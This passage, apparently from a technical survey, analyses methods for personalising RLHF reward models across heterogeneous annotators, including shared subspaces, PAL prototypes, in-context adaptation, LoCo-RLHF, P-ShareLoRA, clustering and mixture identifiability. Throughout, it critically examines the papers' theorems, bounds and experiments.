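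To cover new annotators, Barreto and colleagues propose counting only the shared features towards C and computing each person's head from n₀ comparisons, both during training and afterwards. The heads are then no longer free parameters, but each training annotator must supply n₀ comparisons for the head in addition to the n that enter the bound. With n₀ = 30, the supposed optimum of one comparison per person therefore requires 31. The bound also excludes the error in the head, because the benchmark is the best model restricted to the same n₀ comparisons.

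The advice to recruit as many people as possible therefore applies to testing a finished model, not to learning the subspace.

### Adaptation in the Reward Feature Model

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with paired responses. They used 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing. The network was Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google. The annotators were artificial. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its use of synonyms of words in the prompt, and always chose the response with the higher total score. The model saw the choices but not the 13 properties.

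The standard setting had 60 training annotators, and each property had a 70% chance of being liked. The table shows how well a model with 32 learned features predicted the choices of 500 new annotators. The last column converts accuracy into a correlation between predicted and true reward gaps, assuming the two are jointly Gaussian with mean zero.

| Comparisons from each newcomer | Accuracy | Implied correlation |
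|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.60 |
| 30 | 77% | 0.74 |
| 90 | 79% | 0.79 |

With only 30 comparisons for 32 coefficients, the √(r/n₀) rate gives no useful guarantee. The model does better than the rate suggests, partly because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, and these annotators never choose at random. The small gain from 30 to 90 comparisons would make sense if most of the remaining error came from the frozen features. Incomplete fitting could also explain it, since Barreto and colleagues used a fixed number of small gradient steps.

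Accuracy also rose as they increased the number of training annotators from 20 to 100. They kept the number of examples per annotator roughly constant, so the total number of examples grew about fivefold. This experiment supports recruiting more annotators when the total number of examples can grow, but it does not test how to divide a fixed number of examples among annotators.

Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to ten comparisons per newcomer did no better than leaving it unchanged. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without annotator labels miss what people disagree about. The refit may also have failed to help because the pooled model's last layer had 1,024 features instead of 32, far too many for ten comparisons to determine their coefficients. Two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at chance when given the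 ten comparisons in their prompts, perhaps because the annotators cared about the proportion of vowels.

Barreto and colleagues also used the personalised and pooled rewards to choose responses, selecting one with each reward from up to 40 candidates. The newcomers preferred the personalised choice more often, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced human annotators with existing reward models trained on human preferences, using eight models for UltraFeedback and ten for a second dataset. Each model in turn was treated as the new annotator, with 50 comparisons. The Reward Feature Model matched or beat the pooled reward in most cases. However, the researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, so the test concentrated on the pairs where personalisation can help most.

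### Ideal points and shared prototypes

A linear reward always favours either more of a feature or less of it, but many people prefer a particular amount, for example a summary of about 100 words. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models such tastes with ideal points. The closer a response is to a person's ideal point, the higher its reward. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so a new annotator adds only K − 1 numbers to learn.

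Suppose that the reward is −‖A(φ − a)‖², where φ is the response's feature vector, a is the ideal point and A is a learned matrix. Write a = Pw, with the prototypes as the columns of P and the newcomer's weights in w. With W = AᵀA, the reward gap between two responses is

2⟨WPw, φ₁ − φ₀⟩ − (φ₁ᵀWφ₁ − φ₀ᵀWφ₀).

The personal part is linear in the feature difference, and its parameter vector 2WPw lies in a subspace of at most K dimensions. The model is therefore a shared-subspace model with restricted heads, plus a quadratic term that is the same for every annotator.

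For this version, the *PAL* paper bounds a newcomer's expected loss relative to a learner who knows the best shared parameters and the newcomer's exact weights. The newcomer and the M training annotators each supply n comparisons, and the responses come uniformly from a sphere. With the paper's scaling of the parameters and up to logarithmic factors, the excess loss is of order

√((d² + dK²)/M) + √(K/n).

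The √(K/n) term is the usual error from learning a head. The other term shrinks only as the number of training annotators grows, which agrees with Barreto and colleagues' point that people and comparisons are not interchangeable. The d² in this term comes from learning the entries of W. For d = 4,096, the bound is informative only with well over 17 million training annotators, so in practice it supports the method only when there are few features.

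The experiments needed far fewer people. One used summaries of Reddit posts and two artificial groups, a majority that preferred longer summaries and a minority that preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes and ten comparisons per newcomer, the larger model predicted 91.6% of newcomers' choices, compared with 92.8% for people in the training data. A previous personalised method, which could not adapt to newcomers, predicted about 55%. The Reddit experiment is close to the easiest possible case, since the model only has to find out which of two groups a newcomer belongs to. In simulations where people had mixtures of prototypes, predictions for newcomers became as accurate as those for existing users after about 40 comparisons. The Reddit experiment also used a variant that the theorem does not cover, in which the preferred features depend on the prompt.

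Restricting the weights keeps estimates stable when comparisons are few, but the model cannot represent anyone outside the range of the prototypes. If the prototypes represent preferences for 100 and 300 words, the model will treat a new annotator who wants 500 as wanting 300. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes over time.

### Inferring the reward from examples in the input

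A developer can also skip the fitting step and train a model to infer a newcomer's preferences from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse this idea for linear Bradley–Terry rewards. Their theory covers one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the operation that language models use to combine parts of their input. If zᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, the layer computes

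μ̂ = (1/n₀) ∑ᵢ zᵢxᵢ

and predicts that the newcomer will prefer the first response in a new pair with probability σ(⟨Aμ̂,x⟩). The matrix A comes from training and is the same for everyone. The vector μ̂ is the average of chosen minus rejected features, which Cai and colleagues also used to find the subspace.

Sun and colleagues prove that training has a single best solution. They also prove that, for some populations and feature distributions, the predicted probabilities for some newcomers stay wrong even with unlimited examples. As n₀ grows, μ̂ converges to a nonlinear function of θ₀⋆, and no fixed matrix can recover θ₀⋆ from it for every newcomer. With standard Gaussian feature differences, μ̂ has the right direction but understates strong preferences. For example, if A is correct for parameter vectors of length 1, a newcomer whose vector has length 4 will appear to have one of length about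 1.8. The model then ranks responses correctly for that newcomer, but its predicted probabilities are too close to 1/2. With other feature distributions, the direction can also be wrong.

The obstacle is the fixed linear decoding, since ordinary logistic regression recovers θ₀⋆ from enough binary choices whenever the feature differences cover every direction. Sun and colleagues describe the obstacle as a fundamental limit of binary choices, even for expressive models, which is a broader claim than their theorem supports.

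Their remedy is to add response times, using the same kind of evidence-accumulation model as Echenique and colleagues. In that model, the average choice divided by the average response time equals twice the reward gap, which is linear in θ₀⋆. Suppose J people with identical rewards answer every pair, and the model receives their averaged choices and times. The expected squared error in the prediction is then of order

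1/n₀ + 1/n + 1/J + 1/√(nJ),

where n is the number of examples per group during training. The newcomer's reward need not resemble any in the training data. But the newcomer has to be a group, because for a single person J = 1 and the bound never becomes small. The proof also assumes that the training rewards span all d dimensions, which rules out a smaller shared subspace. The ideal matrix in this case depends only on the covariance of the feature differences, so the newcomer's examples have to determine all d coefficients.

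In simulations, the training rewards came from two clusters, and new annotators' rewards came from either these clusters or an unfamiliar third. GPT-2, a small language model, correctly predicted 92.5% of choices for newcomers from the familiar clusters and 69.4% for those from the third. Using response times lowered accuracy slightly for the familiar clusters, to 90.5%, but raised it to 87.5% for the third.

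Sun and colleagues also used 42 people's choices between food gambles, holding out a small group to serve as the newcomer. Using response times raised accuracy on that group from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16. The gambles had only five features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work with few examples and the thousands of features in a language model's representation.

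## Sharing through annotator descriptions and model adapters

The labelled-annotator model can personalise rewards only for people who supply comparisons, and it works only if a fixed set of features captures what people disagree about. Two methods relax these conditions. LoCo-RLHF (low-rank contextual RLHF) predicts a person's reward from a description, such as their age and education, so it can personalise responses for someone who has supplied no comparisons. P-ShareLoRA adjusts the weights inside the reward network for each annotator and shares part of the adjustment across annotators.

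### Rewards that depend on a description

In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) replace the annotator's label with a description vector c of length d_c. Its entries might be age, education level and survey answers, plus a constant 1 for tastes that everyone shares. The reward is

R(c,s,a) = cᵀΘφ(s,a),

where Θ is an unknown d_c × d matrix. Each entry of Θ specifies how much one item of the description changes the weight on one feature of the response. Asked what a star is, a scientifically minded adult may prefer an answer about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old may prefer one about a glowing ball in the sky. An entry that links age to the complexity of the answer can represent this difference.

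A person with description c has the parameter vector Θᵀc. If Θ has rank r, it factors as Θ = AUᵀ, where A is d_c × r and U is d × r, so the parameter vector equals U(Aᵀc). This is the shared-subspace model with the head restricted to a linear function of the description, Aᵀc, so the model has no free parameters for any individual.

Labelled annotators are a special case. If annotator m's description is a vector of length M with a 1 in position m and zeros elsewhere, then row m of Θ is θₘ and row m of A is that annotator's own head. If everyone's description is the number 1, everyone has the same reward. A rank-one matrix allows people to differ only in the scale of a common reward, much like Liu and colleagues' model, in which an annotator's description determines their reliability.

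### Fitting the matrix and choosing a policy

Lee and colleagues split the comparisons into two parts. On the first part, they maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood over matrices of rank at most r by factored gradient descent, alternating gradient steps on the factors A and U. As in Ding and colleagues' method, a penalty keeps the two factors at the same scale. Here the penalty is ⅛‖AᵀA − UᵀU‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

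This gives an estimate Θ̂, whose singular value decomposition provides r leading directions for descriptions and r for features. The next step rotates both spaces so that these directions come first. In the new coordinates, the true matrix has four blocks:

- The r × r block connects the leading description directions to the leading feature directions.
- Two blocks connect leading directions on one side to the remaining directions on the other. They would be zero if the estimated directions were exact, so their size is proportional to the estimation error.
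- The last block connects the remaining directions on both sides. Its size is proportional to the product of two estimation errors. If each error is 0.1, this block is of order 0.01.

Lee and colleagues set the last block to zero, which leaves

d_c·d − (d_c − r)(d − r) = (d_c + d)r − r²

parameters. With 20 items in the description, 4,096 features and r = 8, the count falls from 81,920 to 32,864. They then estimate the remaining parameters by ordinary logistic regression on the second part of the data. Keeping the two middle blocks allows this regression to correct most of the error in the estimated directions, whereas a head fitted on a frozen subspace inherits the whole error.

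Finally, the developers choose a policy by pessimism, as in the single-annotator case, using a confidence set for the reduced parameters. The policy may depend on the description or give everyone the same response, which is useful when the developers know the make-up of the population but not who is asking. For example, they might collect comparisons from college students and deploy the model to preschool children. If descriptions are unrelated to prompts, the average reward of a response is c̄ᵀΘφ(s,a), where c̄ is the new population's average description, so the developers need to know only c̄ about that population. The coverage coefficient will be large if c̄ lies far from the descriptions in the data.

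### The suboptimality bound

Theorem 2 of Lee and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality is at most of order

Λ √( ((d_c + d)r + log(1/δ)) / N ),

where Λ is the best policy's coverage coefficient in the reduced coordinates. The bound depends on the total number of comparisons, N, and not on how many each person supplies. One comparison per person can be enough, whereas labelled annotators must each supply at least two to reveal a shared subspace in general.

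In the earlier example of 3.28 million comparisons from 65,536 people, setting the constants and Λ to 1 gives a bound of 0.10 for 20-number descriptions and 0.41 for labels, which count as descriptions of length 65,536. Without the rank constraint, the bound for 20-number descriptions would be 0.16. Most of the improvement over labels therefore comes from assuming that 20 known numbers determine a person's reward, rather than from the low rank.

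With labels, N = Mn and the rate becomes √((r + dr/M)/n). Lee and colleagues say this rate matches the result of Zhong and colleagues, but it is smaller by a factor of √r when both bounds are for the average loss per annotator. It equals the rate expected from parameter counting, but it bounds only the average loss, not the loss for each annotator.

### What the bound assumes

The factored search must start close to the true matrix. Lee and colleagues suggest starting from the unrestricted maximum likelihood estimate, which is accurate when the sample is large enough. But a developer with that much data could fit Θ without the rank constraint, so the theorem does not show that low rank makes learning possible with less data.

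The design must also be positive definite, meaning that the d_c·d products of each description item with each entry of the feature difference must vary in every direction across the dataset. This holds if descriptions and feature differences each vary in every direction and are independent of each other. Independence is not necessary, so programmers and novelists may judge different pairs, which the labelled-annotator theorem does not allow.

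The formal version of the bound requires this variation in the observed sample, so there must be at least d_c·d comparisons. For 20-item descriptions and 4,096 features, that is 81,920 comparisons, or 50 from each of about 1,640 people. With labels, it requires every annotator to supply at least d comparisons, which is essentially the condition that kept the labelled-annotator theorem from covering scarce data.

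Theorem 1, which bounds the error in Θ̂, appears to depend on dimension only through a logarithm:

‖Θ̂ − Θ⋆‖ ≤ C₁ √( σ₁ r log((d_c + d)/δ) / (σ_r N₀) ).

Here N₀ is the size of the first part of the data, and σ₁ and σ_r are the largest and smallest nonzero singular values of Θ⋆. In the full statement in the supplement, C₁ contains the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue of the design. If descriptions and features have bounded length, the d_c·d eigenvalues have a bounded sum, so the smallest is at most a constant divided by d_c·d. The error bound therefore grows at least in proportion to d_c·d, which is no better than the single-annotator bound for an unrestricted Θ after conversion to ordinary distance.

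This also affects Theorem 2, because the discarded block is proportional to the square of the error in Θ̂. The block's contribution shrinks faster than the main term as N grows, so it does not appear in the final rate. But with the constants in the proof, it becomes negligible only when N exceeds a threshold of order (d_c·d)⁴, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ in the example. The stated rate therefore applies to fixed dimensions and very large samples.

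The method itself needs far less data. Lee and colleagues simulated 20-item descriptions, 29 features and a rank-3 matrix, which has 580 entries but only 138 free parameters. With between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, their policy had lower suboptimality than two policies based on an unrestricted fit, one pessimistic and one not. Its advantage was greatest when most comparisons involved the same two responses, and shrank as the rank rose from 1 to 5. Their experiments used all the data for both stages because this worked better than splitting it, although the proof requires a split.

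### The PersonalLLM experiment

Lee and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, a public benchmark with 9,402 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. Each prompt comes with responses from eight language models, and ten reward models score every response. Lee and colleagues standardised the ten scores and used them as features, so d was 10. They drew each user's description at random, constructed a low-rank Θ, and simulated choices with the Bradley–Terry model.

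Their policy had lower suboptimality than both unrestricted alternatives at every rank they tried. Adding irrelevant noise features made the alternatives worse, but their policy remained stable. This shows that the rank constraint helps with realistic responses when the low-rank model is true. But the users were random vectors, not people, and their tastes were weighted combinations of reward-model scores, so the experiment provides no evidence that a real person's description predicts their preferences.

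### Sharing part of a model adapter

Both the labelled-annotator model and LoCo-RLHF keep the features fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, instead adapt the reward network itself. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's pretrained weight matrices and adds to each a trainable update that is the product of two thin matrices. In P-ShareLoRA, annotator m's version of a d₁ × d₂ weight matrix is

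Θₘ = Θ₀ + UWₘ.

All annotators share the d₁ × r factor U, and each annotator m has a separate r × d₂ factor Wₘ. Training maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood jointly over U and every Wₘ. If d₂ = 1 and the reward is linear, Wₘ is a head of r numbers, and the method reduces to the labelled-annotator model with a known starting point.

For large weight matrices, the saving is much smaller. Separate adapters have Mr(d₁ + d₂) parameters, and shared ones have r(d₁ + Md₂). When d₁ = d₂, sharing removes 40% of the parameters with five annotators and never more than half, however many there are. A personal factor of rank 32 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix still contains 131,072 numbers.

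### What the adapter theorem bounds

The theorem of Liu and colleagues does not assume that rewards are linear in common features, or that the true updates share a factor exactly. It compares the fit with the best shared approximation. Place all annotators' true updates side by side in one d₁ × Md₂ matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and keep the r largest. Let bₘ be the squared error that this approximation leaves in annotator m's update, and let b̄ be the average of bₘ. With high probability, annotator m's loss relative to a target policy is at most a constant times

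√( log(𝒩/δ)/(νN) + (rd₂ + log(M/δ))/n + √b̄/ν + bₘ ).

The first term is the error from learning the shared factor. The model complexity log 𝒩 is at most of order r(d₁ + Md₂), up to logarithmic factors, and ν = σ_r²/M measures how strongly the weakest shared direction appears across annotators. The second term is the error from learning a personal factor. Liu and colleagues compare their sample requirement with that of Park and colleagues, but the personal part of Liu and colleagues' requirement is larger by a factor of d₂. They also state that the number of comparisons needed for a target loss ε grows like 1/ε, but the square root in the bound implies 1/ε².

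Their interpretation of a large ν as a sign that annotators have similar preferences is misleading, because annotators with identical rewards give ν = 0 when d₂ = 1 and r is at least 2. As in the diversity condition, the bound is best when every shared direction is well represented.

The last two terms are approximation error, which more comparisons from the same annotators do not remove. They vanish if the true updates share a factor of rank r. Otherwise, even a small mismatch adds a lot to the bound. If b̄ = 0.01 and ν = 1/8, the term √b̄/ν contributes about 0.9 to the loss, although the typical error in an update is only 0.1. Much of this probably comes from the proof, which bounds the drop in log-likelihood by the size of the mismatch, while near the truth the expected drop grows only with its square. The term bₘ varies by annotator and tends to be largest for people whose preferences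 have little in common with everyone else's.

The proof also has a gap where it infers accurate parameter estimates from accurate predictions. Its smoothness assumption only prevents rewards from changing too quickly as the parameters change. A reward function that ignores its parameters satisfies this assumption, but then no amount of data could reveal the shared factor. The theorem needs a further assumption that different updates produce noticeably different rewards. The positive-definite design ensures this in the linear case, and Park and colleagues' uniqueness assumption plays a similar role for general representations.

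### Five annotators of Reddit summaries

Liu and colleagues tested P-ShareLoRA on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They chose the five workers with the most comparisons and used 5,373 from each for training and 1,238 from each for validation. They applied adapters of rank 32 to the query and key matrices in the language model's attention mechanism.

On the Llama-3 8B model, the best version of P-ShareLoRA predicted 74.65% of choices, compared with 73.25% for the best existing method. On the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. The best version on each model first trained one adapter on everyone's data, then personalised it. With 6,190 validation comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the gain on GPT-J in particular could be due to chance.

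The theorem gives no useful guarantee at these sample sizes, since rd₂/n is about 24 for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The experiment also does not show how the method performs with scarce data, because each worker supplied thousands of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues also tested which factor to share. One factor of an adapter compresses the layer's input to r numbers, and the other expands those numbers into the output. Sharing the expanding factor gave higher accuracy for all five workers on both models, although earlier work on adapters favoured sharing the compressing factor. The labelled-annotator model shares the matrix that compresses the features and uses a personal head to turn the result into a reward, so the finding does not directly support a shared subspace of final-layer features.

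### When descriptions do not predict preferences

The three approaches need different information and leave different errors.

| | Labelled annotators | LoCo-RLHF | P-ShareLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded with each comparison | Who made it | A description of who made it | Who made it |
| Numbers learned per annotator | r | None | rd₂ per adapted matrix |
| Personal reward without any comparisons | No | Yes | No |
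| Error that remains with more data per annotator | Reward outside the shared subspace | Reward that the description does not predict | Update outside the shared factor |

LoCo-RLHF fits one pooled reward to all people with the same description. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, it will predict that all of them are indifferent to length, however many comparisons they supply. If descriptions are unrelated to preferences, the model reduces to one reward for everybody, with all the problems of pooling. Adapting to a new population can also fail if the description is only a proxy for what determines preferences. For example, if older annotators prefer technical answers because more of them are engineers, the fitted effect of age will be wrong for a population in which older people are no more likely to be engineers.

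A person's own comparisons do not have this weakness, whether a developer uses them to fit a head or supplies them as examples to a model like that of Sun and colleagues. Suppose the subspace is known, feature differences are standard Gaussian, and the person's parameter vector has length 1. If the description misses a part of length b, its error is b. A head fitted to n₀ comparisons has an error of about √(5r/n₀), where 5 is roughly the reciprocal of the logistic curve's average slope, about 0.2. The fitted head becomes more accurate than the description once n₀ exceeds about 5r/b². With r = 8, that takes about 80 comparisons if the description accounts for half the squared length of the parameter vector, and about 400 if it accounts for 90%.

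A developer who has both annotator labels and descriptions can append each annotator's unit vector to their description. The head is then the prediction from the description plus a personal correction. Because the label already determines the description, the combined design is not positive definite, and the data alone cannot separate the two parts. A penalty on the corrections would resolve this, keeping people with few comparisons close to the prediction and letting those with many move away from it.

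## Clusters of annotators and missing annotator identities

Developers can also personalise a system by sorting annotators into a few groups and fitting one reward to each. Five versions of a language model are much easier to maintain than 100,000. But the developer has to infer the groups from people's choices, which is possible when the data record who made each comparison. Without that record, a deeply divided population can produce exactly the same data as an indifferent one.

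### Fitting clusters with known identities

Park and colleagues take the representation from their joint fit and keep it fixed. They then look for K heads β₁, …, β_K that maximise

∑ₘ maxₖ ∑ᵢ log Pₖ(yₘᵢ),

where Pₖ(yₘᵢ) is the probability of annotator m's i-th choice under head βₖ. The inner maximum assigns each annotator to the cluster that best explains their choices. Each cluster then gets the policy that maximises its fitted reward.

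Their Theorem 3.4 bounds the average loss over all annotators, each measured against a target such as that person's own best policy. Leaving out a smaller term, the bound is a constant times

(1/γ) · [ (log(2K/δ) + rK log(n/r))/n + r log(𝒩/δ)/(γ²N) + D² ]^(1/4).

The first term is the variance, which grows with K because every cluster adds r coefficients to estimate. The second is the error from learning the representation. The third is the bias from giving everyone in a cluster the same reward, and it falls as clusters become more uniform.

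D is the average discrepancy between an annotator and their cluster. An annotator's discrepancy is the largest difference, over all permitted heads, between the expected log-likelihood of their choices and that of the cluster's choices. If everyone judges pairs from the same distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula simplifies this discrepancy to B/2 times the distance between the annotator's average vector of chosen minus rejected features and the cluster's.

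The term rK log(n/r)/n appears too large. If K = M, every annotator can have their own cluster, so the procedure amounts to fitting separate heads, whose average squared error is of order r/n, but the term gives rM/n. Replacing n with N in the denominator would fix this and reflect that members of a cluster pool their comparisons.

Even with that change, the theorem does not show that clusters reduce the error. With r = 8, K = 5, n = 40,960, δ = 0.05, and γ and all constants set to 1, the part log(2K/δ)/n alone adds about 0.11 to the loss bound, compared with 0.014 for learning a personal head. The theorem also keeps the assumptions of the personalised version, including at least about d comparisons from each annotator. It therefore gives no guarantee when individuals supply little data, and this lack of data is one of the reasons Park and colleagues give for clustering.

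The procedure also omits pessimism, because a confidence set would have to allow for every possible grouping. The theorem instead assumes that the data cover every policy well, not just the target policy.

### Where the fourth root comes from

The proof starts from a clustering lemma, which shows that using K cluster heads instead of a separate head for every annotator lowers the log-likelihood per comparison by at most order √(1/n) plus the average discrepancy D. By curvature, a log-likelihood gap of G implies a mean squared reward error of at most about G/γ², and the policy's loss is proportional to the square root of that error. This second square root gives a rate of n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of the four times needed at a rate of n^(−1/2). It also means that an average discrepancy of 0.01 adds about 0.1 to the bound.

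In the single-annotator proof, the log-likelihood gap is already of order 1/n, so only one square root remains. The clustering lemma instead applies one worst-case bound to all heads and all assignments. Park and colleagues attribute the slow rate to this bound and to the inequality they use to control the maximum in the objective.

A faster rate is plausible when the clusters differ clearly. Once each annotator has made enough comparisons to identify their cluster, learning each cluster's reward becomes a single-annotator problem with about N/K comparisons, and the error should be of order √(rK/N).

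### Clusters made of noise

Assigning each person to the best-fitting cluster can produce spurious groups. Suppose everyone is indifferent, and each person makes three choices between a formal and an informal response. With K = 2, the best fit puts everyone who happened to choose the formal response at least twice in one cluster, and everyone else in the other. On average, 75% of the choices in each cluster then go the same way, so the fitted reward gaps are +1.1 and −1.1 instead of zero. The gaps shrink to ±0.23 with 50 comparisons per person, but recruiting more people does not reduce them. The theorem's error term for assignment therefore has to depend on n and not only on N.

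The experiments so far are small. Park and colleagues sorted the five Reddit workers from the P-ShareLoRA experiment into two clusters. On LLaMA-3 8B, the clustered rewards predicted choices significantly better than the pooled fit. Five workers are too few to test whether the method can find groups in a large population.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a related method on 21 workers from the same dataset. They learned a vector of 16 numbers for each worker and used the vectors to form two groups. The pooled reward predicted 52.1% of choices, and the two group rewards predicted 53.2% and 52.7%, all barely better than chance. The highest cosine similarity they list between two workers' vectors is 0.45. With 21 random vectors of that length, about seven of the 210 pairs would be at least that similar,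 so the groups may reflect noise.

### One anonymous comparison per person

Suppose that nobody recorded who made which comparison. Consider two populations that judge responses only by how formal they are. In the divided population, half the people have a parameter of 2 and half have −2. In the indifferent population, everyone has a parameter of 0. The table shows what we could learn from different kinds of data.

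| Data from each person | Outcome | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two responses whose formality differs by 1 | Chooses the more formal one | 50% | 50% |
| Two such choices | Makes the same kind of choice twice | 79% | 50% |
| One choice among three responses with formality 1, 0 and −1 | Chooses the middle one | 12% | 33% |

Single pairwise choices can fail to distinguish populations when opposing groups differ in size, not only when they are equal, as in earlier examples. Since σ(z) − ½ is an odd function of z, a person with parameter vector −θ exactly cancels out a person with θ. If 60% of people have θ and 40% have −θ, the data look the same as if 20% had θ and the rest were indifferent. Both populations have the same average parameter vector, 0.2θ, but people disagree much more in the first.

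Disagreement is also ambiguous when annotators must choose one of two options. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, views that a choice between two options cannot express, or both.

### Choosing among three responses

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses an example like the divided population to prove that single pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of linear rewards. It then restates a 2012 economics theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that it is enough for each person to choose their favourite of three or more responses once. The choice model is the multinomial logit, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets by making the probability of choosing a response proportional to e raised to its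 reward.

A small calculation shows why the third response helps. If one response has reward z and two others have reward 0, the probability of choosing the first is

e^z/(e^z + 2) ≈ 1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27

for small z. If z averages zero across the population, the linear term vanishes but the squared term remains, so disagreement raises the response's share above one third. With two responses, the expansion is ½ + z/4, and the squared term is missing.

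The theorem requires three further conditions. The features must vary continuously in every direction around zero. People's parameters must be independent of the prompts and responses they see. This condition fails if programmers and novelists rate answers to their own prompts. Extreme parameters must be rare enough for the moments (averages of products and powers of the parameters) to determine the distribution.

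The identification theorem also assumes unlimited data and gives no error rate. With 4,096 features, the covariance matrix of people's parameters alone has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Learning them from single choices would be infeasible without further structure, such as a shared subspace.

Pairwise choices can also identify the distribution of rewards if the data show which choices came from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one person's reward can be recovered from their choice probabilities on enough varied pairs (at least d). They also write that no finite number of pairwise choices per person identifies the distribution, but their proof covers only one choice per person, and two are enough under the conditions of the three-way theorem. Single choices between similar responses determine the odd moments of the parameters, and the joint probabilities of two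 choices by the same person determine the even moments. This fits Shirali and colleagues' earlier finding that two linked choices reveal how much annotators disagree.

### Mixtures of a few types

The problem is smaller if we assume K types of people, each with its own reward, and estimate these rewards and the share of each type. In *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, Oh and Shah (2014) study the case where each type has its own score for each of d items. Each person has one unknown type and compares n pairs drawn at random from a fixed list.

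They begin with a warning example from earlier work. In one population, half the people rank four items a, b, c, d and half rank them b, a, d, c. In another, half rank them b, a, c, d and half rank them a, b, d, c. If each person reveals only their ranking of two or three items, the two populations produce identical data. The populations differ in whether people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, so telling them apart requires someone to compare both pairs. The three-way theorem does not apply here, because people who never deviate from a ranking have infinitely large reward gaps.

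Oh and Shah give conditions under which learning is possible. Each type has an outcome vector, whose entry for each pair of items is the probability of choosing the first minus the probability of choosing the second. These vectors must be linearly independent. It is enough for the types to be about equally common and for the cosine similarity between any two outcome vectors to be below 1/(2K) in absolute value. The comparisons must also connect all the items, because two items can be placed on one scale only if a chain of comparisons links them.

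Their method multiplies together choices made by the same person. As with a shared subspace, products of two choices determine only the space that the outcome vectors span. Identifying the individual vectors takes products of three choices, so each person must make at least three comparisons. A ranking algorithm then converts each type's estimated choice probabilities into scores.

For well-separated types and a few comparisons per person, the number of people required is of order

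K^3.5 d³ (log d)⁴,

provided that K is well below d^(2/7). With two types and 100 items, this is about 450 million people if one sets all constants, including the power of K, to 1. If each person judges a fixed fraction of the listed pairs, the figure falls to about a million. The guarantee is polynomial, but far from practical. It also excludes two groups with exactly opposite rewards, because their outcome vectors lie on one line, even though two comparisons per person reveal such a division.

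With larger choice sets, a single anonymous choice per person can be enough. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (Tang, 2020) shows that two types with known shares are identifiable from the choice probabilities on all subsets of at least three items, except for a negligible set of parameter values. Learning the mixture to a relative error of ε takes on the order of d³/ε² choices, assuming that the items are similarly popular and that every such mixture is identifiable for some fixed number of items. Tang conjectures that the second assumption holds for four items.

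For 100 items and an error of 10%, d³/ε² is 100 million choices, each from a set of 99 or 100 items. This might be feasible for products in an online shop, but not for long AI responses. Tang cites earlier work by Chierichetti and colleagues showing that choices among two and three items are enough when there are two equally common types.

### Expectation–maximisation

In practice, researchers usually look for groups with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's model. Chidambaram and colleagues combine it with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on choices without fitting a separate reward model, by treating the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training as its reward. Their procedure, EM-DPO, repeats two steps:

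- For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each group. It is proportional to the group's estimated share of the population times the probability that the group's model assigns to all of that person's choices.
- Set each group's share to its average membership probability. Then retrain each group's model on all the data, weighting every annotator's comparisons by their membership probability.

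Suppose two equally common groups have estimated reward gaps of +1 and −1 on some pairs. A person who chooses the first response once belongs to the first group with probability 73%. After three such choices, the probability is 95%. Soft assignments keep these probabilities instead of treating the likelier group as certain, so a population of indifferent annotators need not be split into two groups.

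If the retraining step is exact, the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. But nobody has proved that EM-DPO finds the right groups, or how much data it would need. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the starting point and that the procedure may stop at a saddle point. Their printed algorithm starts at one, because it begins with K identical models and equal shares. Every annotator then belongs equally to every group, so all the models receive the same update and remain identical. In the experiments, they avoid this by starting from a standard clustering of the data. The theorem on three-way choices covers what could be learned from unlimited data, not whether EM would learn it.

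An experiment tested the value of three-way choices on synthetic users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made only one choice. The table shows how accurately the best model for each personality predicted that personality's choices.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
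| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved the results for the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the results with known groups remained. Some of the gain may also come from the fact that any choice among three options gives more information than a choice between two.

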